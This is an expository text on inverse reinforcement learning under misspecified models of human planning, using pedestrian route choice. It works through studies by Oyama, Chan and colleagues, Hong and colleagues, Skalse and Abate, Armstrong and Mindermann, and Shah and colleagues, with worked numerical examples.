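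If plants fill another 10 percentage points of the view, people will walk an estimated 2 m further per 100 m under the standard model and 4 m under the local one. The 95% intervals, 0.9 to 4.7 m and 1.4 to 6.3 m, overlap a great deal. A crosswalk is equivalent to 28.7 m of walking in one model and 28.0 m in the other, so the choice of model mostly affected the estimate for plants, the feature whose perception was in doubt.

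The 410 walks clearly favour the local account of how people perceive greenery over the global one. The two simple models differ by 3.9 in log-likelihood, so the local model makes the whole set of walks $e^{3.9}$, or about 50, times as probable. Both models have four weights, so neither is more flexible. Adding the local term to the standard model produces a gain that would occur by chance only about once in 200 times, while adding the global term to the local model gains almost nothing.

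But 50 to 1 is modest evidence for a theory of how people plan. Spread over 410 walks, the gain makes each about 1% more probable, and all of it could come from four walks that each became 2.7 times as probable. On Oyama's held-out walks, the improvement was 0.8%. In Oyama's earlier study of the same walks, which used a simpler measure of greenery, letting the noise vary with the distance to the destination improved prediction by about 8%. In the table above, too, the separate noise scale improves the fit about twice as much as making greenery local. The comparison also leaves out other planners, such as people who know the green streets near home but not elsewhere.

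Oyama also tested a model in which walkers give less weight to everything further ahead. Discounting each later step by 1% to 4% improved the fit slightly, and heavier discounting made it steadily worse. Walkers may therefore still care about the distance ahead even if they don't know about the trees there.

The standard and local models lead to different advice about where to plant greenery. Oyama simulated extra greenery on part of one avenue to attract people from a busier avenue nearby. The standard model predicted that walkers would switch, but the local models predicted hardly any change because people on the busy avenue couldn't see the new trees. When Oyama also added greenery to the side streets connecting the two avenues, the local models predicted that many people would turn off the busy one. Shibaura Institute of Technology's *Global-Local Path Choice Model* (2024), a statement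 from Oyama's university, therefore recommends planting on streets that connect directly to the busiest ones. So far this advice depends on simulated walkers. A city could test it by planting the avenue first and the side streets a year later, and counting pedestrians after each.

### Tests in which the true reward is known

Nobody can say which greenery weight is closer to the truth in Yokohama. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) avoided this problem in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with known rewards and known biases. Some, for example, overestimated their control over events or were too optimistic, and others looked only a few steps ahead. They modelled each bias as a change to the Bellman equation.

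One set of tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A program observed up to 30 of a person's moves and calculated the probability of each reward, and the researchers scored it by log-loss. Ignoring the moves and treating all 64 rewards as equally likely gives a loss of log 64, or about 4.16. The program could do worse than that when it assumed soft optimality and the person had a systematic bias.

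Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a person on a small grid who plans at most four steps ahead. She goes to a nearby reward because a more distant one is beyond her planning horizon. A program that models her as having considered both infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

When the program assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it still did much better in many cases than when it assumed soft optimality. Assuming that short-sighted people discount the future also helped, even though they actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

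Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured how the error in the reward grows as the assumed planner gets further from the real one. Their measure of the gap between planners is

$$D = \sum_s w(s) \sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ gives the person's real choice probabilities, $\tilde\pi$ gives the probabilities that the assumed planner would produce with the true reward, and $w(s)$ is how often the person is in state $s$. It is zero if the two planners make the same choices.

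Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing an 8-by-4 grid to reach a goal worth 3. The walkers could fall into lava on the way or settle for a nearer stop worth 1, and 30% of their moves went astray. Some underestimated how often this happened, and others cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with $D$, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues also prove that a small, contrived bias can cause a huge error, but the biases they simulated did not.

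The error depends on whether the bias consistently favours the same feature, as well as on the gap between planners. For the walkers who set off towards their goal, $D$ is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or 0.19, in each direction. But the error in the greenery weight is 1.39 with outward walks alone and zero with a balanced sample.

#### People landing a spacecraft

The same study also had ten real people play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The reward to be inferred was the pad's position, which the researchers had set themselves. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Anyone who assumed they were skilled would therefore tend to guess that the pad was closer to the crash site than it really was.

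The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the human planner. They then inferred the position of the pad under a series of assumed planners, from a nearly optimal pilot to the imitation itself. The imitation was bound to do well, since it had also generated the behaviour. More usefully, the error shrank steadily as the assumed planner got closer to the imitation, so a slightly wrong planner gave a slightly wrong position. However, the researchers inferred only one number, and errors are harder to detect in a route model with correlated features.

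These findings are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, whose simulated people were often far from soft-optimal. A large mismatch can make the inferred reward useless, but each step in reducing it can still help.

Hong and colleagues also simulated players who were still learning the game, and again found smaller errors as the players' behaviour approached the assumed behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result for cases where we know only that a learner's average shortfall from the best choices eventually shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can infer which action such a learner prefers in each state, but nothing more about the structure of the preferences. For example, an observer could eventually infer which route to work a newcomer to a city prefers, but not how many extra metres she would walk for its trees.

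A wrong assumption can also distort rewards learned from people's judgements. Many methods ask people which of two clips of behaviour they prefer and assume that they choose the one containing more reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that people's answers fitted better with the assumption that they judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Rewards learned under this assumption also matched human preferences more closely. For example, a clip of someone hurrying through an unpleasant underpass contains little reward, but a viewer may approve of it as the quickest way home.

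### Behaviour that no reward reproduces

A flexible reward can misrepresent what biased people want and also fail to imitate their behavior. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Their simulated drivers crossed a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, on which a car slipped sideways 40% of the time. The drivers planned as if some of the objects weren't there, and tended to overlook the ice.

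The researchers made the task easy for standard inverse reinforcement learning by giving it the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. It only had to estimate the bonus for driving on ice, the amount of noise and the discounting of later rewards from 100 recorded drives. If one assumes that the drivers saw the ice, the obvious explanation for driving on it is that they like it.

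The fitted model was still more erratic than the drivers and sometimes missed the goal. Where two patches of ice lay between cones, the drivers crossed both about equally often, but the model crossed the first and largely avoided the second. Banerjee and colleagues picked this scenario to show that this failure can happen, so it is little evidence of how common the failure is. The walkers between the station and the office are a simpler case, since no single greenery weight can produce 80% one way and 20% the other.

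Adding noise to a model doesn't make up for assuming the wrong planner. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) simulated walkers who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits of different value. A model that could adjust only the noise predicted 20% of their next moves correctly, while one that estimated how far ahead each walker looked predicted 44%. The fitted noise was about the same for short-sighted and far-sighted walkers, so it couldn't be used to tell which of them planned badly. The better model had an advantage, since it had the same form as the program that generated the moves.

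### How a known bias can make choices more informative

Suppose a researcher knows that a walker's weight on length is −1 per 100 m and wants to find out whether her weight on greenery is +0.2 or +0.5 per 100 m. She can take a bare route of 300 m or a 500 m route with greenery along 300 m of it. The bare route has a reward of −3, and the greener route has a reward of −4.4 under the lower greenery weight or −3.5 under the higher one. A walker who plans exactly takes the bare route in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from her choice which weight she has.

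Another walker compares only the first street of each route. The bare route starts with 100 m of plain pavement, worth −1. The green route starts with a 130 m street, 100 m of it green, which is worth −1.1 if her weight is +0.2 and −0.8 if it is +0.5. She takes the green route only if her weight is +0.5, so a researcher who knows how she plans can tell from a single walk which weight she has. A researcher who wrongly thinks she plans exactly would infer from a walk along the green route that her weight is at least +0.67, higher than either possible value.

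Chan and colleagues describe the difference with *mutual information*, which measures how much observing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward:

$$I(\theta;\pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta\mid\pi).$$

Here $H(\theta)$ is the entropy of the possible rewards before observing the behaviour $\pi$, and $H(\theta\mid\pi)$ is the average entropy remaining afterwards. With two equally likely weights, $H(\theta)$ is log 2, or 0.69. The exact planner's choice provides no information about the weight, while the short-sighted walker's choice provides the full 0.69.

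They found the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. There were four possible values for how much the driver cared about speed, so the initial uncertainty was log 4, or 1.39.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log-loss after observing | Information gained | Similarity of learned and true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
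| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much she cared about speed. With shorter plans, a driver who cared enough about speed would go off the road to overtake, which revealed her preference. The last column comes from a separate estimation method and equals 1 when the learned weights are in the right proportions. The researchers gave both methods the exact number of steps the driver planned ahead and started the separate method's search from the true weights, so these results are for favourable conditions.

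Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Researchers can hardly train pedestrians this way, and those who only have the routes must first find out what biases the walkers have.

She could also find a bias that isn't there. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) studied a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and learn from uncertain results. Psychologists often fit such choices with a model that lets people learn more from good news than from bad, or more from results that confirm their choices. When the researchers fitted this model to a simulated learner that drew unbiased statistical conclusions, the fit showed both biases.

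The walkers who chose between a gentle slope and steep steps could produce the same mistake. They were soft-optimal, and 82% took the slope on the way up, compared with 50% on the way down, because steepness bothered them only when climbing. Suppose that the slope starts in the direction of the office and the steps start in the direction of the station. A researcher who omits steepness but includes a term for direction, $\delta$, would get $\theta + \delta = 1.5$ from the upward walks and $\theta - \delta = 0$ from the downward ones, where $\theta$ is a general liking for the sloping route. Both $\theta$ and $\delta$ would then be 0.75. She would wrongly conclude both that these people like the sloping route in either direction and that they are biased towards streets that point at their destination.

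## Which departures from the assumption are harmless, and which are not?

Simulations like those of Chan and colleagues measure the error for one kind of walker at a time. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked more generally which wrong assumptions about how a person plans still let a researcher recover a good enough reward, whatever the person's true reward is.

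### What counts as good enough

A walker has a true reward $R^*$, and her real planner $g$ turns it into behaviour, meaning a probability for each street at each corner. The researcher assumes a planner $f$. With unlimited data, she settles on a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The planner $f$ is *robust* to $g$ if, for every possible $R^*$, every such $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate also require that the method give a close enough answer when the assumed planner is right, and that $f$ be able to reproduce any behaviour that $g$ can produce.

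In the 2023 paper, two rewards are "close enough" in the weak sense if they have the same best behaviour. They are close enough in the strict sense if they rank all behaviours the same way, so that for any two ways of choosing streets, the same one has the higher average total under both rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when one can be turned into the other using only potential shaping, multiplying everything by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

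Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance. They collect all the rewards that differ from $R$ only by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes, pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length, and divide it by that length. Calling the result $s(R)$, the distance is

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert .$$

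It is 0 if the two rewards order all behaviours alike and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. A reward that makes every behaviour equally good is 0.5 away from every reward that does not. (The paper also describes 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but by this formula a right angle gives 0.71 and 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees.)

Hong and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between rewards, which can mislead. Doubling every weight moves a reward far without changing any preference, while a slight liking for trees and a slight dislike of them are close together despite being opposite preferences.

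The new distance also limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average total that behaviour $\pi$ earns under $R_1$. If $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that does not depend on the rewards. The bound is relative to the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour, so a large distance can go with a loss of very few metres.

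### Three planners compared

Skalse and Abate analyse exact optimisation, maximum causal entropy (which on an ordinary street map is soft optimality) and *Boltzmann rationality*. A Boltzmann-rational walker chooses street $j$ at corner $i$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\,[r_{ij}+V^*(j)]/\mu},$$

where $V^*(j)$ is the value of the best route onward and $\mu$ is the noise scale. This is the model that came second in the Pittsburgh taxi study.

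| Assumed planner | Departures that leave the best behaviour right | Departures that leave the whole ordering right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any planner that gives every street some probability and the best streets the most | A wrong noise scale |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise scale, and others with no simple description | A wrong noise scale |

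Exact optimisation is the most fragile assumption because it uses so little of the data. The researcher considers only which streets people take at each corner, not how many people take each one. Every possible set of streets then corresponds to exactly one class of rewards with the same best behaviour. If the real planner ever produces a different set than an exact optimiser would, she infers the wrong class. For example, if one person in a thousand wanders onto route A by mistake, she has to conclude that A is as good as C. Even perfect optimisers would not reveal the full ordering, because there are finitely many sets of streets and infinitely many orderings.

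Under Boltzmann rationality, the more popular of two streets is inferred to be the better one whether pedestrians split 60–40 or 90–10. The researcher may be wrong about how people err and still identify the best street, although the preference weights she infers may be very inaccurate.

Soft optimality lacks this tolerance because its choice probabilities also depend on how many routes each street leads to. In the earlier example, routes 1 and 2 are worth −3.9 each and share their first street, while route 3 is worth −4. Boltzmann-rational walkers with a noise scale of 1 take route 3 48% of the time and each of the others 26% of the time. A researcher who assumes soft optimality infers that route 3 is better by 0.59, when it is worse by 0.1. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and assume Boltzmann rationality when walkers are soft-optimal. If routes 1 and 2 are worth −4.2 each,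 these walkers still choose the shared street 62% of the time, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it leads to the best route.

### The wrong noise scale

Routes don't reveal the overall size of the weights, so assuming the wrong noise scale only multiplies every estimated weight by the same factor. If the walkers' noise scale is 1 and the researcher assumes 0.5, every estimated weight is half its true size, but the ranking of routes stays the same.

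Misjudging the noise is the only departure from the assumption that preserves the reward's ordering. Two rewards produce the same soft-optimal behaviour if and only if they differ by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes. Those changes also preserve the ordering, and the only other change that does is rescaling the reward, which has the same effect as changing the noise.

Skalse and Abate show that a planner would be useless if it ignored the size of the reward and its choices varied smoothly with the reward. Shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the walker's behaviour unchanged, so under every reward she would have to behave as she does when she wants nothing.

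The theorem covers cases where the noise scale depends on the reward, so people who love trees may choose more erratically than people who hate crossings, as long as the researcher estimates the two groups separately. It does not cover noise that varies from corner to corner. In Oyama's Yokohama model, where choices are noisier far from the destination, the value of a crosswalk changed from 31 m to 27 m.

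### A walker who undervalues the far end of the trip

Suppose a walker discounts by a factor of $\gamma$ per street and never turns back. She can reach the office by one 210 m street, or by two 100 m streets that meet at corner $k$.

The plain reward is −1 per 100 m. To make a shaped version for $\gamma = 0.9$, give corner $k$ a potential of 10. This adds 9 to the street that leads to $k$ and subtracts 10 from the street that leaves it, so their rewards become +8 and −11. The way through $k$ is worth the same as before:

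$$-1 + 0.9\times(-1) = -1.9, \qquad 8 + 0.9\times(-11) = -1.9 .$$

Walkers with either reward therefore behave identically. The table shows the share of walkers who go through $k$ under each reward, on the original map and after some changes.

| Situation | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 55% | 55% |
| Discount factor 0.95 | 54% | 41% |
| No discounting | 52% | 29% |
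| Discount factor 0.9, new 50 m alley from $k$ to the office | 75% | over 99% |

The last row shows that a problem can arise even when the researcher has the right discount factor. She assigns the new alley a reward of −0.5 based on its length. Under the shaped reward, walkers then collect the +8 on the way to $k$ and avoid the −11 that used to cancel it. Closing a street, as before, would not cause this problem.

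Now suppose the walkers discount at 0.9 and the researcher assumes that they don't discount. She sees 55% of people go through $k$ whichever of the two rewards they have, so she must give the same answer in both cases. But without discounting, going through $k$ is better under the plain reward, and the direct street is better under the shaped one. The two rewards are at distance 1 from each other, so her answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

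Skalse and Abate prove that this happens on any map where choices affect where people end up, and for any two different discount factors, however close together. If the factors differ by $\Delta$, a potential of size $x$ shifts the comparison by $\Delta x$. The theorem allows any reward, so $x$ can be large enough to outweigh everything else.

### A walker with the wrong map in her head

In an earlier example, half the walkers had never heard of route C, so the researcher underestimated their liking for greenery. If walkers wrongly believe a route exists, the researcher can instead overestimate that liking.

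Suppose a bare street of 300 m leads from the station to the office. Walkers believe there is also a shorter route, 100 m along a tree-lined street to a gate and then 100 m down an alley, but the gate is locked. They don't care about trees, and their weight on length is −1 per 100 m. They score the route through the gate −2 and the bare street −3, so 73% set off for the gate, find it locked, walk back and take the bare street.

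The researcher's map shows no way through the gate, so 73 people in 100 appear to walk 200 m under trees for no reason. If she keeps the weight on length at −1, each trip to the gate and back multiplies a route's exponential by $q = e^{2(\theta_G-1)}$, and the average number of such trips in the model is $q/(1-q)$. Setting this average to 0.73 gives $q = 0.42$ and a greenery weight of +0.57, although the true weight is zero. The fitted model also predicts that 18% of people will visit the gate at least twice, even though real walkers remember that it was locked.

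The corresponding theorem is as severe as the one about discounting. If the walkers' beliefs about where their choices lead differ from the researcher's at even one point, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The proof relies on rewards that depend on both a choice and its outcome. For example, going down the alley can have one reward if it leads to the office and another if it ends at a wall. The walkers act on the first reward and the researcher's model uses the second, so she cannot infer the second from their walks.

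The earlier level crossing example shows this with uncertain outcomes. Suppose walkers believe the barrier is up half the time, when it is up 90% of the time. Their rewards are −2 for the short cut with the barrier up, −8 for the short cut with it down, and −4 for the safe way round. They expect an average of −5 from the short cut, so most of them avoid it. A researcher who assumes the walkers know the real odds concludes that the short cut is worth −5 to them at those odds, when it is worth −2.6, which is better than the safe way. She would advise the railway against a sign showing how rarely the barrier is down, even though the sign would help walkers.

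### Small differences in behaviour

The real planner may also differ from the assumed one by a tiny amount in no particular pattern. Skalse and Abate show that the resulting error in the inferred reward is guaranteed to be tiny only if rewards that are far apart always produce noticeably different behaviour. They also show that no planner whose choices vary smoothly with the reward meets this condition.

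The three routes from the station show why. With weights of −1 on length and −0.5 on a crosswalk, routes A and B are both worth −4. If the weight on greenery is +0.34, C is worth −3.98 and attracts 34% of walkers, and if it is +0.32, C is worth −4.04 and attracts 32%. C is the best route under the first reward and the worst under the second, so the distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum. Sampling error alone could make one reward look like the other, since the standard error of C's share in 1,000 walks is 1.5 percentage points.

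For a city planner, though, the two results are practically the same, since people will walk 34 m further for 100 m of trees under one and 32 m further under the other. If +0.34 is correct and the city sends everyone along A, each person loses the equivalent of 2 m of walking. The distance is 1 because 2 m is the whole gap between the best route and the worst.

Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem. Subtracting 50 from all three routes, as if people hated leaving the station, makes both rewards large but leaves the differences between routes tiny. Requiring a minimum difference between routes would exclude this example, but the researcher would have to know in advance that people are not nearly indifferent.

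### How far do these results reach on a street map?

Route models usually have a handful of features, no discounting, and one set of weights for trips to many destinations. The noise result still holds for these models, because dividing every weight by the same number leaves the ordering unchanged on any map. Skalse and Abate say that such positive results survive any restriction on the reward, but this is true only if the restriction allows the rescaled rewards. Suppose the true noise scale is 2 and the true weights are −1 on length and +0.5 on greenery. A researcher who assumes a noise scale of 1 and also fixes the length weight at −1 gets +0.42 for greenery from the choice between A and C. She reports that people will walk 42 m further for 100 m of trees, when they will actually walk 50 m.

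The discounting theorem is harder to transfer. The 2024 paper assumes a discount factor strictly below 1, so it doesn't formally cover a researcher who assumes no discounting, although the example with corner $k$ shows the same mechanism in that case. More importantly, weights on length and greenery cannot produce a reward of +8 for one bare street and −11 for the next. Without such rewards, small discounting errors can have small effects. Suppose two routes split at the station and differ only in a park thirty streets later. If walkers discount by 1% per street, the park counts for $0.99^{30} = 74\%$ of its value, and a model without discounting underestimates the greenery weight by 26%. At 0.1% per street, the error is 3%.

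Having few features does not by itself make a wrong discount factor harmless, however. Suppose two routes each consist of two 100 m streets, and one route climbs 10 m on its first street while the other climbs 10 m on its second. Walkers who don't discount split evenly between them, however much they dislike climbing. A researcher whose model has no discounting would find that the weight on net climb is undetermined. If she instead assumes a discount factor of 0.99, she expects people who dislike climbing to prefer the route that climbs later, so the even split leads her to estimate a weight of exactly zero. A factor of 0.9999 would also give zero. If the true weight is −0.05 per metre, she will then predict that half of people choose a café 30 m uphill over an equally good one on the level, when only 18% do. Whether the wrong discount factor is harmless depends on whether some combination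 of the features behaves like a potential, as net climb does here.

Pooling trips to many destinations helps if people discount. The terms that shaping adds to a route of $T$ streets from $o$ to $d$ sum to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(d)-\Phi(o).$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, this depends on the number of streets unless $\Phi(d)$ is zero. If the data include trips to every corner by routes with different numbers of streets, every potential must be zero. The lookalikes that the theorem relies on then disappear, even when each street has its own reward. Skalse and Abate's proof covers a single decision problem, so the theorem remains unproved for pooled trips like these.

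Wrong mental maps are a similar case. Most route models give a street the same reward wherever it leads. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their theorem about transitions no longer applies under that restriction, but add that robustness may still fail. A wrong map leaves the whole ordering right only if people who hold it behave exactly like people with the right map and a different noise scale, which will rarely be true. The locked gate produced an error of 0.57 in a model with just two features.

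That example also breaks the condition that the assumed planner can reproduce the observed behaviour, since no weights make the model send 73% of people to the gate exactly once. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, this alone makes the method "not robust", even if the error is negligible. Models with few features will break this condition very often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* treats a wrong planner and an insufficiently flexible model as separate kinds of misspecification, and the gate example has both.

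When each street has its own reward, background knowledge can make the method reliable only if it restricts both the walkers' true reward and the estimate. Skalse and Abate show that when the assumed discounting or transitions are wrong, for every true reward a very different one fits the same behaviour. Knowing that some true rewards are unlikely therefore doesn't help on its own, and a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit doesn't help much. The rules described earlier that fix an average reward in each state, including one that Rawat and Rust cite, likewise give the right reward only if the walkers' own reward obeys them.

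#### Worst cases and typical errors

A planner counts as "not robust" if even one reward is bad. The lookalike rewards also become more extreme as the departure shrinks. In the example with corner $k$, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the researcher uses 0.901. The shaped reward then reverses the preference between the two routes only if the potential at $k$ exceeds 199. That makes the first street worth about +178, so the walker would enjoy 100 m of bare pavement as much as she dislikes walking nearly 18 km. No sensible researcher would consider such a reward, and the theorem does not quantify the problem for plausible ones.

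*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* outlines a more useful calculation. The analyst chooses a set of plausible rewards that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and makes sure the method returns a reward from the same set. If the planner is robust on that set, the error stays within the limit with at least 95% probability. The paper leaves open which sets would work for particular data, such as walking routes.

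*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both Skalse and Abate and Hong and colleagues for the view that reward inference can be very brittle. The theorems support this view better than Hong and colleagues' experiments, in which errors mostly shrank as the assumed planner improved. Both results can hold, because an error can shrink steadily for ordinary rewards and still be unbounded across all possible rewards. A researcher who suspects that her walkers don't know about a locked gate can roughly estimate the resulting error for her own city by simulating people with plausible weights and an outdated map, then fitting her model to their walks.

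## Can the planner be learned along with the preferences?

A researcher can simulate walkers with an outdated map only if she already suspects that their map is outdated, so it would be better to learn how people plan from the walks themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward fits any behaviour if one picks a suitable planner. Most of those planners are absurd, but their paper mainly argues that the usual remedy, Occam's razor (preferring the simplest explanation that fits), doesn't work here.

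### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Suppose a walker always sets off down the street that points towards her office, and so takes a 420 m route when a 400 m route is available. All five pairs in the table produce exactly this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the best route | Minds distance, likes facing the office |
| Takes the street that points most nearly at the office | Minds distance only |
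| Makes the same turns whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the turn with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each turn she actually makes, 0 for the others |
| Takes the turn with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each turn she actually makes, 0 for the others |

Most people would take seriously only the first two pairs, in which she either enjoys facing her goal or is saving herself the trouble of comparing routes. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the other three degenerate.

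Simplicity here means low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given a planner and reward that fit the walker's behaviour, a program can reproduce that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few extra instructions. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The degenerate pairs come very close to that minimum, because each consists of the behaviour program plus a line or two. Simplicity also hardly distinguishes a sensible pair from its mirror image, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner favours low reward instead of high.

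Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the minimum, because it has to specify how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to include the sizes of many such effects. Ideas of what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The claim about length remains a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a sensible pair.

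If the reward could be anything, even cautious advice can lead to a large loss. Suppose each of two routes could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If an adviser recommends one of them, the walker may lose 2 compared with taking the better route. If the adviser tosses a coin instead, she may still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that no advice can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible.

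### Can a better kind of simplicity help?

One reply is that the same argument would also show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the world by laws acting on initial conditions, but one could instead combine an empty set of laws with a list of everything that ever happened. Simplicity still seems to find the real laws, because the list is enormously long unless the program that prints it contains them. Similarly, the shortest program for a walker's behaviour may well contain her real planner and reward.

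This is a good reply to the conjecture. If the reply is right, the sensible pair is about as short as the degenerate ones. But similar length gives no reason to prefer the sensible pair, and nothing in the program labels which part is the reward.

A small difference in length could in principle break the tie, since a standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit. But the difference may favour the wrong pair. The shortest program for someone who wants a short walk is probably "minimise distance". Read literally as a planner and a reward, that program describes a walker who wants a long walk and always chooses the route she likes least.

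Armstrong and Mindermann consider two other repairs. The first counts running time as well as length, which might penalise a planner that has to run the behaviour program once for every possible turn. But the planner that ignores the reward runs it only once, so it avoids the penalty. The second requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but one can get round this by using one degenerate pair north of the river and another south of it.

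Examining the person's reasoning is more promising. In one example, a poker player, Alice, decides to stay in a hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would show what she wants.

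A program that models the walker might add a number to the length of each street, based on the angle between the street and the direction of the office. That number could represent a preference for facing the office or a guess about the extra distance. The programmer could label it "discomfort" or "extra distance, estimated", but the label wouldn't be evidence for either interpretation, and the parts of a brain have no labels. If the number disappears once somebody tells her the true distance, that suggests she was guessing.

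People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, because no amount of observation can supply them. A researcher who wants to learn the planner therefore has to make some of these assumptions.

### A short list of planners

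The most direct way is to write down a few ways in which people might plan. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences and specific planning biases together. For a planner $p$ and weights $\theta$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta,p\mid \text{walks}) \;\propto\; P(\text{walks}\mid\theta,p)\,P(\theta)\,P(p).$$

One of the biases was *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives nearby rewards far more weight than a constant discount rate would, so people change their minds as a temptation gets closer. For example, suppose a woman sets out for the gym, which is worth 10 to her. The shortest route takes 40 minutes and passes a cake shop after 20. A cake is worth 5 to her, and she has time for only one of the two. She divides the value of a reward $t$ minutes away by $1+t/10$. At home, the gym is worth 2.0 and the cake 1.7,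 so she leaves for the gym. At the shop door, the cake is worth 5 and the gym 3.3, so she goes in.

If she foresees this, she may take a longer street that avoids the shop and reaches the gym in 45 minutes, an outcome she values at 1.8 while still at home. A researcher who assumes exact planning would infer that she prefers cake if she enters the shop, and that she likes something about the longer street if she takes it. If the list includes both kinds of hyperbolic planner, one set of preferences explains both walks.

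This approach depends on the real planner being on the list of candidates. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misjudges the time and misses the deadline. A program that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

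Jacob and colleagues infer how much planning each person does, together with what that person wants, instead of choosing a planner from a list. Their method assumes that everyone plans by running the same step-by-step calculation and that their planning differs only in when they stop. In human chess games, the estimated amounts of planning correlated with the players' skill, so they seem to measure something real.

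Someone who looks three streets ahead won't react to a park until she is three streets away, so the corner at which trees begin to affect her route can show how far ahead she plans. But a late reaction could also mean that she planned the whole trip without knowing the park existed, or that, like Oyama's walkers, she responds to trees only once she sees them.

### A planner learned from examples

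Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner without a list. They modeled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns the probability of each move. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. The mirror-image pair also satisfies this assumption, so they added one of two further assumptions.

In the first method, the researcher knows what people wanted in some of the tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the program then holds the planner fixed and searches for the reward that explains people's behavior in the other tasks. The second method has no known rewards. It assumes people are close to optimal, starts with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards.

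Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated people in random 14-by-14 mazes where seven squares had a reward or a penalty. Some of the people planned optimally. Others looked only a short way ahead, discounted hyperbolically with or without foreseeing that they would, or over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a noisy version. The score is the true reward earned by planning well for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results over the six precise and six noisy kinds.

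| Model of the planner | Precise people | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on noisily optimal behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near-optimal and adapts | 84–87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, no network | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner helped most when the researcher didn't know how noisy people were. Shah and colleagues are still fairly pessimistic, because a network plans only approximately and they think the resulting errors outweigh the benefit of learning. They are right about precise people, for whom an exact calculation with slightly wrong assumptions beat every network, but the exact calculation did much worse than the learned planners for noisy people.

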